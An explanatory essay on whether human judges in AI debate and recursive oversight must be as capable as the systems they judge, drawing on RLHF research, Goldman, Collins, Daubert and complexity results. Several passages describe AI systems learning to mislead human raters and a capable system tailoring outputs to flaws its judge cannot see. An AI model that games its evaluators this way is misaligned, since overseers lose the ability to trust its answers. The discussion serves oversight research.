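# Must the judges of AI systems be as capable as the systems they judge?

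## What are debate and recursive oversight, and why is the judge's competence in doubt?

Debate and recursive oversight are methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge picks the winner. In recursive oversight, AI systems that people already trust help a person oversee the next, more capable system, which may then help oversee the one after it. The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept or reward a system's answer. Both methods belong to a field called scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines by the question of how to supervise an AI system reliably when its capabilities may exceed the evaluator's.

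Both methods still need a judge to decide who won the debate or combine the helpers' answers, and she may understand far less than the systems she is judging. Researchers disagree about how much this gap matters.

### Training by approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Collecting these preferences is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, a reward predictor, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to give answers that the predictor scores highly.

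This loop measures approval rather than correctness, and approval is a good guide to quality only where people can recognise quality. A bakery owner about to sign a 140-page lease might ask an AI system whether any clause could ruin her. If the system answers, in one clear and confident page, that none could, she has no way of telling whether that is right. She therefore rates what she can see, the clarity and the confidence, and training on her rating strengthens both, whether or not the answer is correct.

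*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts the limits of human evaluators among the method's fundamental problems rather than its tractable ones. People evaluate difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and wherever an answer can mislead them, training rewards the model for misleading them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence that this happens. In its experiments, feedback training raised people's approval without necessarily making the answers more correct.

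A reviewer may be unable to check an AI system's work because the system acts faster than she can read or because it works outside her expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) mentions both reasons. The bakery owner could deal with the speed by closing her shop for a week to read the lease, but she still wouldn't know what half the clauses do.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. She can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. She cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well; their example is a robot doing a backflip. In a third group, she would miss an answer's flaws unless somebody pointed them out. The criticism may itself be wrong, in which case somebody has to point that out too, and so on. In debate, this exchange continues until the judge has enough information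 to decide.

### A debate from question to verdict

Two copies of the same AI system, here called Alice and Bob after Irving and his co-authors' debaters, receive the lease and the owner's question. Alice answers that no clause threatens the bakery. Bob answers that clause 41 makes the tenant pay for rebuilding the roof. They could have given the same answer, since the rules don't require either of them to defend a falsehood.

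They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice says clause 41 covers only "the Premises", which the lease defines as the inside of the shop. Bob says the definition, in Schedule 2, also includes "the structure above". Alice says this means the suspended ceiling. Bob quotes the next line of the schedule, which lists joists, rafters and tiles. Alice can say nothing more that would change the owner's mind. The owner reads the line, sees "tiles", and declares Bob the winner.

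She has read perhaps five lines out of 140 pages. She ruled on whether a line in Schedule 2 mentions roof tiles. This is the final sub-question, the small disputed point that the judge decides directly at the end of a debate. The debate could be short because the rules keep it to a single line of argument. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case. Exposing one flaw is enough to win, and a debater who abandons a challenged point for a new one has conceded. The judge can simply be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.

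According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the point of debate is that the opponent brings out information that the judge would not have known to ask for and would not get by looking at an answer in isolation.

The quotation from Schedule 2 has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small pieces of a document that is too long for the judge, but they add that this works only if the revealed piece cannot be a lie. In practice, then, software other than Bob should fetch the line. They also expect a reward predictor, trained on human verdicts, to decide most training debates, because human time is scarce. After training, the developers can use the opening answer and skip the argument.

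Debate depends on what the proposal calls its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The claim is empirical and may hold for leases but not for other subjects. If Alice can invent a reading of clause 41 that Bob cannot refute in terms the owner understands, Alice will win the debate.

Experimenters test whether having an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as a single expert arguing for one answer. In a consultancy about the lease, the owner might hear only Alice. The remark about the inside of the shop would sound sensible, and nobody would tell the owner to check Schedule 2.

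### One round of recursive oversight

A different procedure can check the same lease without an opponent. The owner cannot judge the whole document, but she can usually tell whether a single paragraph makes her pay for something. Developers train a model on her answers to questions of that size until it answers almost as well as she does and thousands of times faster. She can spot-check the model because she can still answer these questions herself.

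Now she takes on the whole lease with the model's help. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as which clauses make the tenant pay, which definitions each of those clauses depends on, and whether any of them lacks an upper limit. The model goes through hundreds of such questions in a minute, and she combines the answers into a verdict she could not have reached alone. Developers use verdicts like this to train the next model, which learns to deal with entire leases. In the next round, the new model is her helper, and she might ask whether the lease, the bank loan and the insurance policy together leave her exposed.

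*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes roughly this scheme, using a person called Hannah as its example. The scheme is a simple form of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train each new model to imitate the person working with the previous one. In a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to evaluate do parts of the evaluation.

The guide adds that the models improve with every round while Hannah stays the same human. This makes it important to distinguish the unaided judge, who is the owner alone with her lease, from the assisted judge, who is the owner together with the AI systems and tools that help her. A claim that human oversight can keep up with AI may be true of the assisted judge but false of the unaided one, and the assisted judge is only as good as her help. If the first model has picked up her mistaken idea of what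 "indemnify" means, they will both make that mistake, and make it quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly objects that AI systems that monitor other AI systems run the same risks as the systems they watch.

In this form of recursive oversight, the judge also has to find a good way to split the question into parts. In a debate, the debaters choose which parts to examine, and the judge has to tell, at most, whether a proposed split is fair.

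### What "competent" can mean

People who argue about whether a judge is competent often mean different abilities. Competence to produce is the ability to find the answer oneself, which a property lawyer has for the lease and the bakery owner does not. Competence to check is the ability to tell whether a claim or step is right once someone has laid it out, as the owner can with the line about the tiles. Awareness of limits is knowing which claims one cannot check and placing no more confidence in them than is justified.

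Suppose the debate had instead ended with Alice saying that the clause exempts "fair wear and tear" and that a leaking old roof is exactly that. Whether a court would agree depends on past cases, but the claim is in ordinary English and the owner knows what wear and tear looks like on an oven, so she may feel quite sure of an answer she has no grounds for. Nothing warns her that she is no longer competent to check. Only awareness of limits would help her here, by making her say that she cannot decide.

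Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot confidently judge. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In their view, a debate that ends in honest ignorance does no harm, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that they must have competence, training and authority. Article 14's list does not include the ability to do the system's work oneself. The list is closest to competence to check. It also covers part of awareness of limits, since it mentions the system's limits but not the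 overseer's. These duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

### Keeping pace, or deciding small questions

On one view, the judge must keep pace with the system, because a verdict is only as good as the understanding behind it. As systems improve, more of their disputes will end with questions like what counts as "fair wear and tear", where the last step looks simple but is not. Irving and colleagues make much of this case themselves. Sophisticated arguments depend on concepts that the judge may not have, and people routinely reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules. A debater who needs an unfamiliar way of reasoning must first persuade the judge that it is sound, which might prove impossible. Many questions also require weighing a lot of evidence together, while a debate follows one thread. Legal scholars have noticed the same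 difficulty. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of having humans monitor systems whose purpose is to outperform humans. Someone who holds this view can still accept an assisted judge, provided that the judge has good reason to trust the assistance.

On the other view, the judge need only decide small final sub-questions correctly, and the systems do the rest. The usual example is the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if a second champion replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. Counting gets no harder however well the champions play. The 2018 proposal supports this view with an analogy from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve, in which a judge of limited power can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone.

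The same authors infer from that analogy that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above that threshold. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for general readers, says that humans "might simply be poor judges", either because they are too biased or because they are not clever enough to judge even the simplest disputed facts.

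Much of the disagreement is about whether that threshold stays fixed or rises with the ability of the debaters. If it stays fixed, it would be enough to test judges against it and train those who fall short. If it rises, a judge who passes today will fail with some later system, and she may not notice when that happens.

### The gap in late 2026

The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and its judge, and it can be measured only on a specific task. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving says that debate requires debaters who are better than the judge, but that what "better" means will depend on the task. The debaters know more than the judge in some tests and might reason better in others.

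Figures from inside one laboratory show that the gap between judge and system varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's agents (AI systems that do long pieces of work by themselves) completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats company data of this sort as proof that real research is much messier than benchmarks suggest and that AI systems are much less capable at it. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems already surpass their judges at every task. Checking their work is still a concern, though, because TechRadar's *AI agents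 ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work the agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

Benchmarks have problems too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a system is expected to complete at a given success rate, such as 50%. In March, METR (2026) wrote that the best models were saturating its tasks, so results depended more on choices in the analysis. METR has since added far longer tasks, but its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

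Part of the difficulty is that AI systems are measured against people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) found the rate of improvement robust but the time horizons themselves much less so. No human had succeeded at some of the tasks, so METR had to estimate how long a person would have taken.

How fast the gap is changing is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent some weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take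 much of this conclusion on trust.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This evidence is secondhand and covers only a few tasks. If those tasks are representative, AI systems are improving fastest where a machine can check the result, and they lag in judgement, the skill a human judge would most want an assistant to have.

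## Must a judge be able to do the work in order to assess it?

People asked this question long before AI existed. In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias proposes that temperance is a knowledge of knowledge, which lets the temperate man tell what he and others know from what they only think they know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, recounts how Socrates tests this idea on medicine by asking whether one man can examine another's claim to knowledge and tell a real doctor from a pretender.

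In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can examine another doctor. Someone who has only knowledge of knowledge might see that the doctor knows something. To find out whether it is medicine, he would have to ask about health and disease, and he could not judge the answers without understanding health and disease himself. Socrates says the same about watching the doctor at work. Critias wanted something close to an awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge and other people's, but Socrates replies that nobody can have this in a subject without being competent in it.

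The argument's weak step is about watching the doctor at work, because a patient who knows no medicine can often tell whether her fever has gone.

### What a novice can go on

Alvin Goldman's paper is about a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. She has no opinions about their subject, or none she trusts enough to use, and she must decide before she could become an expert herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman asked whether the novice could have good reason to trust one expert more than the other, and he examined five kinds of evidence she might have.

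A novice choosing between two experts can listen to their arguments, but most of what experts say in support of their conclusions is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot find out for herself whether it is true. She is also badly placed to tell how strongly their evidence supports those conclusions, so following an argument rarely gives her grounds to accept its conclusion. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks it is reasonable, though not conclusive, to infer that the first probably knows more. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because a well-coached witness can give them too. He also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training an AI system to win debates creates a similar incentive to seem convincing.

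According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a novice can choose between experts either by assessing the issue herself or by assessing how reliable the experts are. Goldman and his successors chose the second approach because the first looked hopeless. Debate between AI systems is an attempt to make the first approach workable, since its final sub-question, like the one about the roof tiles, is meant to be one a novice can assess herself.

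The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with some simple probability why this can mislead her. Suppose an expert believes a claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds in its favour by four, so a novice who began at 50 per cent should move to 80. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same view by a separate route, the odds go up fourfold again, and the novice should be about 94 per cent sure. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the novice should stay at 80. In general, if X is the first expert, Y the second and H the claim, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

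P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

A follower who copies X equally often whether X is right or wrong has a ratio of one, even if he copies X only 40 per cent of the time rather than always. Two instances of the same AI system that give the same answer may be close to this case, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that choosing between experts by counting how many hold each view is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's argument against it. Goldman relies on the principle that further opinions add no weight if they aren't independent. Coady holds that this principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. If people choose their guru carefully, for example, the size of his following is some evidence about him.

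Credentials and ratings have a similar weakness. An examiner passes a student who has mastered the methods and beliefs the examiner already accepts, so a degree is also a form of agreement among experts.

Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues, who found that 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to notice, and it also undermines agreement among the field's experts as evidence.

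Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and he uses them to answer Socrates. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody can check this today, but on that day anybody in Santa Fe can look up. A statement can therefore be esoteric when the expert makes it and exoteric later. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, where there were many possible answers and guessing would have failed, the novice can conclude that the expert has knowledge the novice lacks. The same goes for someone who repairs a broken car or air-conditioning system. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others or train them. Recursive oversight depends on passing trust along in much the same way.

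But the method works only where the truth becomes known in time. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. He calls his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom".

### Talking like a physicist

Goldman's novice stays a novice, but the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a position between novice and practitioner, most fully in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as practitioners do without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with specialists. A science journalist may have some of it, as may a laboratory manager who trained in another field.

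Collins had spent decades studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. He and a working physicist each answered a set of questions about the field, and nine other researchers in the field read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not decide which answers were the physicist's, and two picked Collins's. In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had heard talk about colour all their lives, could pass in conversation as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as people who had it.

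This suggests that a judge of AI systems who could never have done the work can still understand what the specialists are arguing about and ask sensible questions. But the researchers were only trying to tell who was a physicist. Collins did not have to find the wrong claim in a new physics paper, which is what competence to check would require. A person can pick up a field's errors along with its way of speaking, and a judge who has become fluent may feel surer than she should.

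A judge also needs years in a community of specialists to acquire interactional expertise. If an AI system develops an idea that no human specialist uses yet, she can learn to talk about it only from the system she is judging or another like it.

### Scientific evidence in court

American trial judges face Goldman's problem because they decide which expert testimony a jury may hear. From 1923, the main test was general acceptance, which required a judge to find out what the relevant scientists thought of a method but not to form her own view of it.

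The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for morning sickness. Their experts had reanalysed earlier studies and reached conclusions that the published research did not support. The Court told trial judges to consider whether the theory could be tested and had been, whether it had been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gave wrong results, and whether the field accepted it. None of these factors is necessary or sufficient on its own. Judges were to assess the experts' methods and leave the conclusions to the jury. In effect, the Court asked judges to check scientific work and assumed they could do so without being able to produce it themselves.

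Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted this in a partial dissent. He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability (whether some possible observation could show it to be wrong), and he suspected that some federal judges would not know either. When the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski complained that judges without scientific training now had to settle disputes between respected scientists in their own fields, but he went on to settle the dispute in this case and ruled against the families.

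Rehnquist's suspicion turned out to be justified, at least for state judges. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 of them, randomly sampled to represent state judges across the country. The response rate was 71 per cent for the first part of the survey, and 81 per cent of the judges completed the second. They overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4 per cent of error rate.

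These numbers measure how well judges understood two of the Court's criteria, not how often they let in bad science or kept out good science. A judge who cannot explain an error rate might still notice that an expert has never measured one. Some of the judges also had less reason to learn the criteria. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) point out in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* that only a little over half of the judges came from states that followed *Daubert*.

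The judges gave most weight to general acceptance, and studies of published court opinions, which Krafka and colleagues review, suggest the same preference. The Court had told judges to examine the experts' reasoning, but they continued to ask what other experts thought. In Goldman's terms, they could not assess the arguments, so they relied on how many experts agreed. That may have been the wiser course for a judge who knows her limits, but the judges' enthusiasm for gatekeeping gives little sign that they recognized their own.

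Federal judges, meanwhile, became stricter about expert testimony. Krafka and colleagues compared a survey from 1991 with one they sent to all 619 active federal district judges in November 1998. By 1998 judges were more likely to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and then limit or exclude it. *Daubert* evidently changed what judges did, whether or not it improved their understanding of science. Few of them start with much scientific training. *How Experts View* (2025) cites a finding by Christa Laser and colleagues that 7.35 per cent of federal judges have an undergraduate degree in science or technology.

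Thirty years after *Daubert*, the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence still thought trial courts were misapplying the rule on experts. Arnold & Porter's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023) quotes one appeals court's complaint that some courts had been "opening the gate indiscriminately". Under the amended rule, as Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* explains, whoever offers the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The side that wants the testimony accepted therefore has to make it checkable, and the judge doesn't have to learn the science. A debate between AI systems could work the same way, with the judge ruling against any debater who fails to put a claim in a form she can check.

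### Is checking easier than producing?

AI safety researchers debate a more general claim, that checking an answer is usually easier than coming up with one. If this is true, a judge can assess systems that are much more capable than she is.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and at Anthropic, defends the claim that work is easier to assess than to do. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, he gives the example of software. People are bad at finding bugs, which is why there are so many. But if an AI system points to a line of code and supplies an input that makes the program misbehave, a programmer can check whether the complaint is right. Leike sees the same pattern in many other places. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not have played in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without knowing how to build one. Computer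 scientists mostly believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. He thinks the claim also holds for academic research, including AI alignment research. This matters to his plans because he would like AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

Leike concedes that there are exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A member of his audience pointed out that digital signatures are easier to check than to produce, since only the holder of a secret key can make one but anyone can verify it. So even within cryptography, whether checking is easier depends on the task's design.

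Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, put the claim even more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that checking is much easier than producing in practically every area of research and development. He argues from experience. A research group may spend years looking for a method that works, and other groups, having seen it work, can then adopt it in weeks. If checking were as hard as finding, each of those groups would have had to repeat the original research, and science could hardly build on itself. On this view, people could assess an AI system's proposal for a better way to supervise AI as they would any other researcher's new result. They could study the proposal, run experiments on it and ask other systems to attack it.

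John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the computer-science version of the argument that checking is easier than finding is close to circular. The problems people have in mind belong to a class called NP, which is defined as problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are already known to be easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he gave a counterexample. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop.

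Wentworth also gives the everyday example of portable air conditioners. Many have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the room and undoes part of the cooling. A second hose would largely fix this. Buyers nevertheless give one-hose machines excellent reviews, because they feel the cold air coming out of the front and do not think about the warm air leaking in. Christiano disputed how serious the flaw was, but the example is still a good reply to Leike's smartphone example. It is also a problem for Goldman, who had counted a working air-conditioning system as something a novice could verify. A novice can verify that the system cools the room, but may never think to ask whether it does so well.

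Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and its best-known pessimist, doubts that people can reliably check the work of a system cleverer than they are. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that no output of a very capable AI system is both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He has compared people in this position to medieval engineers who receive the plans for an air conditioner. They could inspect every part and build the machine correctly, but the cold air would still surprise them because they do not know the physical law it depends on. He also expects a capable system to choose its outputs for their effect on the checker. If it is trying to win approval, it will search for flaws that its particular judge cannot see, whereas the flaws in an ordinary product are accidental. He adds that human experts on alignment cannot agree about which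 human work on the subject is good, so he doubts that they could grade a machine's.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Leike's programmer checks that a reported bug exists, but to approve the whole program she would have to check that it has no bugs, and Leike says that an assistant might not find every problem. One example is usually enough to show that something has a flaw, while showing that it has none may take as much work as making it, or more. Debate replaces the second task with the first, so it gives the judge the advantage the optimists describe only where a capable opponent would find the flaw and could make the judge see it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when this holds for idealised judges, but their proofs do not establish how well people will do.

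A similar reply applies to Wentworth's example of a program that stops. Nobody can check every such program, but the person who wrote this one can normally explain why it stops, perhaps by pointing to a counter that goes down by one on each loop. That explanation is easy to check. A judge may therefore be able to accept only answers that come with their reasons. Yudkowsky believes, roughly, that the answers she most needs are among those she would then have to refuse, in which case this policy does not help.

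### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and used on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for each result. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

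Hardly anyone could produce these results. When a problem had been open for decades, the specialists who now have to assess the solution had failed to find one themselves. If Socrates were right, no human could judge the manuscripts.

A computer can do most of the checking for many of these proofs. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write out a proof in full. The software then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the earlier steps, and the check is the same however brilliant the proof is and whoever wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had such a formal version just after publication.

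Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims. The two can differ for mundane reasons. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 minus 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this may prove a theorem that is true of Lean's subtraction but false of ordinary subtraction. Or a theorem may apply only to objects that meet two conditions, when no object can meet both. Lean will accept a proof of it because no object could be a counterexample.

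To check a formalised result, a person has to understand the definitions and know what specialists mean by the question, which takes far less competence than finding or even following the proof. Somebody with good interactional expertise in the field might manage it, though a formal definition can be subtle enough to need a practitioner. The check needs particular care if the AI system wrote the formal statement as well as the proof. This happened with an earlier set of ten results in August. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model itself had formalised each argument. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* accordingly lists the translation from ordinary proof to code among the things that experts still had to validate.

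The other 58 per cent or so of the main results had no formal version at that point, so the judge needs to be able to read their proofs. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The day after the October release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A good school pupil can recognise a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, when somebody points to it. But finding this one meant reading a research paper closely, and deciding whether the proof could survive it took an expert.

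Seventeen changes in a day to a collection of 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because few people could have read much of the collection by then.

Everybody here needs the kind of competence that consists in awareness of limits, including people who will never read a proof. The number in the headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) is the number of groups into which OpenAI had sorted the manuscripts. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that one group may hold a main result together with its consequences or alternative proofs, and that the results were at different stages of verification. A careful reader would be very confident of a result if Lean had accepted the proof and a specialist had read the formal statement, and less confident if nobody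 had read the statement. She would suspend judgement about an unformalised proof that no expert had checked, since OpenAI itself warned that some unformalised results might contain errors.

If she is a novice, she can do none of the checking and is left with Goldman's kinds of evidence. She can't follow the arguments, and other experts had not had time to agree or disagree. An advisory group of mathematicians had helped OpenAI decide how to publish, but Exame reports that this was not an endorsement of the proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* calls the group independent but also says that OpenAI formed it, so she might want to know how independent it is. OpenAI plainly gains if people believe the results. Her best evidence is the track record, since Lean has accepted many of the company's earlier and current proofs. How far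 that record supports the remaining manuscripts depends on why they have no formal version yet. They are probably about as reliable as the others if nobody has tried to formalise them, but they may be less reliable if somebody tried and got stuck.

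## How can a weaker judge decide between two stronger debaters?

Debate gives an AI system a reason to find mistakes like the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts and point them out to the judge. To work out how much a limited judge can then decide, Irving and colleagues first simplified the problem by replacing the human judge with a computer program that makes no mistakes but can run only briefly. They let the debaters compute anything.

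### From checking an answer to judging a debate

"A short time" here means polynomial time, in which the program's number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If it grows with the square, a question twice as long takes four times as many steps. In exponential time, a question one character longer may take twice as many steps, so even fairly short questions take too long for any computer to answer.

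Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, which have a fast solution method. If a powerful system gives her an answer and evidence for it, she can also settle the questions in NP, the class of easily checked problems that Wentworth discussed. For example, a finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in.

A second system lets her go further. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. A judge who can compare any two destinations cannot tell from the answer "Alaska" whether somewhere better exists. But if Bob is free to name a better place and can't, Alaska must be the best. In symbols, Alice wins on question q if

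∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she can make some statement x such that, whatever Bob replies (y), the judge's program H decides for her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, she can settle every question in the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Even with little memory, a computation can run for a very long time. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits fits on a line of paper, but a computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to run through all its values. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

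Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. The judge cannot count them all, so she asks Alice how the total divides between the lower and upper half of the range. Alice says 41,538 and 36,961. The judge adds these up and gets Alice's total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong. Bob says the upper half is wrong. Alice then divides that half in two, Bob again says which part is wrong, and after at most 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. Alice says 999,997 is prime. Bob says it is 757 times 1,321, which the judge checks by multiplying.

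If Alice had given the right total, Bob could not have won, because she could have answered truthfully every time. The judge has only added, compared and checked one number, and her work grows slowly as the numbers get larger. For numbers of up to 300 digits, she would need only about a thousand rounds, although there would be far too many primes for any computer to count. The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they continue until they disagree about one step. This version works only if chance plays no part in the simulation.

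Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Cross-examination

In the prime-counting debate, the judge still has to follow every round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little she could read and still decide correctly. They define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits, each a yes or no) she needs to read.

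Their main technique is cross-examination. Any fixed computation on inputs of a given length can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An "and" gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice says the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her working or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks that gate's output against its two inputs, using the values Alice wrote down. Bob wins if the output is wrong for those inputs, or if Alice's own working ends in 1. Otherwise, Alice wins.

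If Alice's final answer is wrong, her working must first go wrong at some gate, and Bob can point to that gate. If her working is right throughout, he has no such gate to point to. The judge can decide the dispute without understanding what the computation is for.

She does have to read which gate Bob means. In a circuit of about a million gates (2^20, or 1,048,576), a gate's number takes 20 bits. Reading Alice's output for that gate takes one more bit, and reading the two inputs takes two, which makes 23. In general,

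bits the judge must read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit, so a billion gates would require about 33.

The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. In a long debate that settles a PSPACE question, the judge must do a polynomial amount of work at the end to decide who won. Alice can write out that work for her, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits, can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed table of advice for each question length.

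The paper also proves that the judge can't get by with reading much less. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, she must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing which bits to read at random hardly helps. The paper's conclusion says that she needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit question, regardless of how complex the problem is. That figure is closer to the minimum than to what every problem needs. If her own work at the end of the debate took a circuit of n³ gates, the upper bound would be 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the question.

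### What the proof takes for granted

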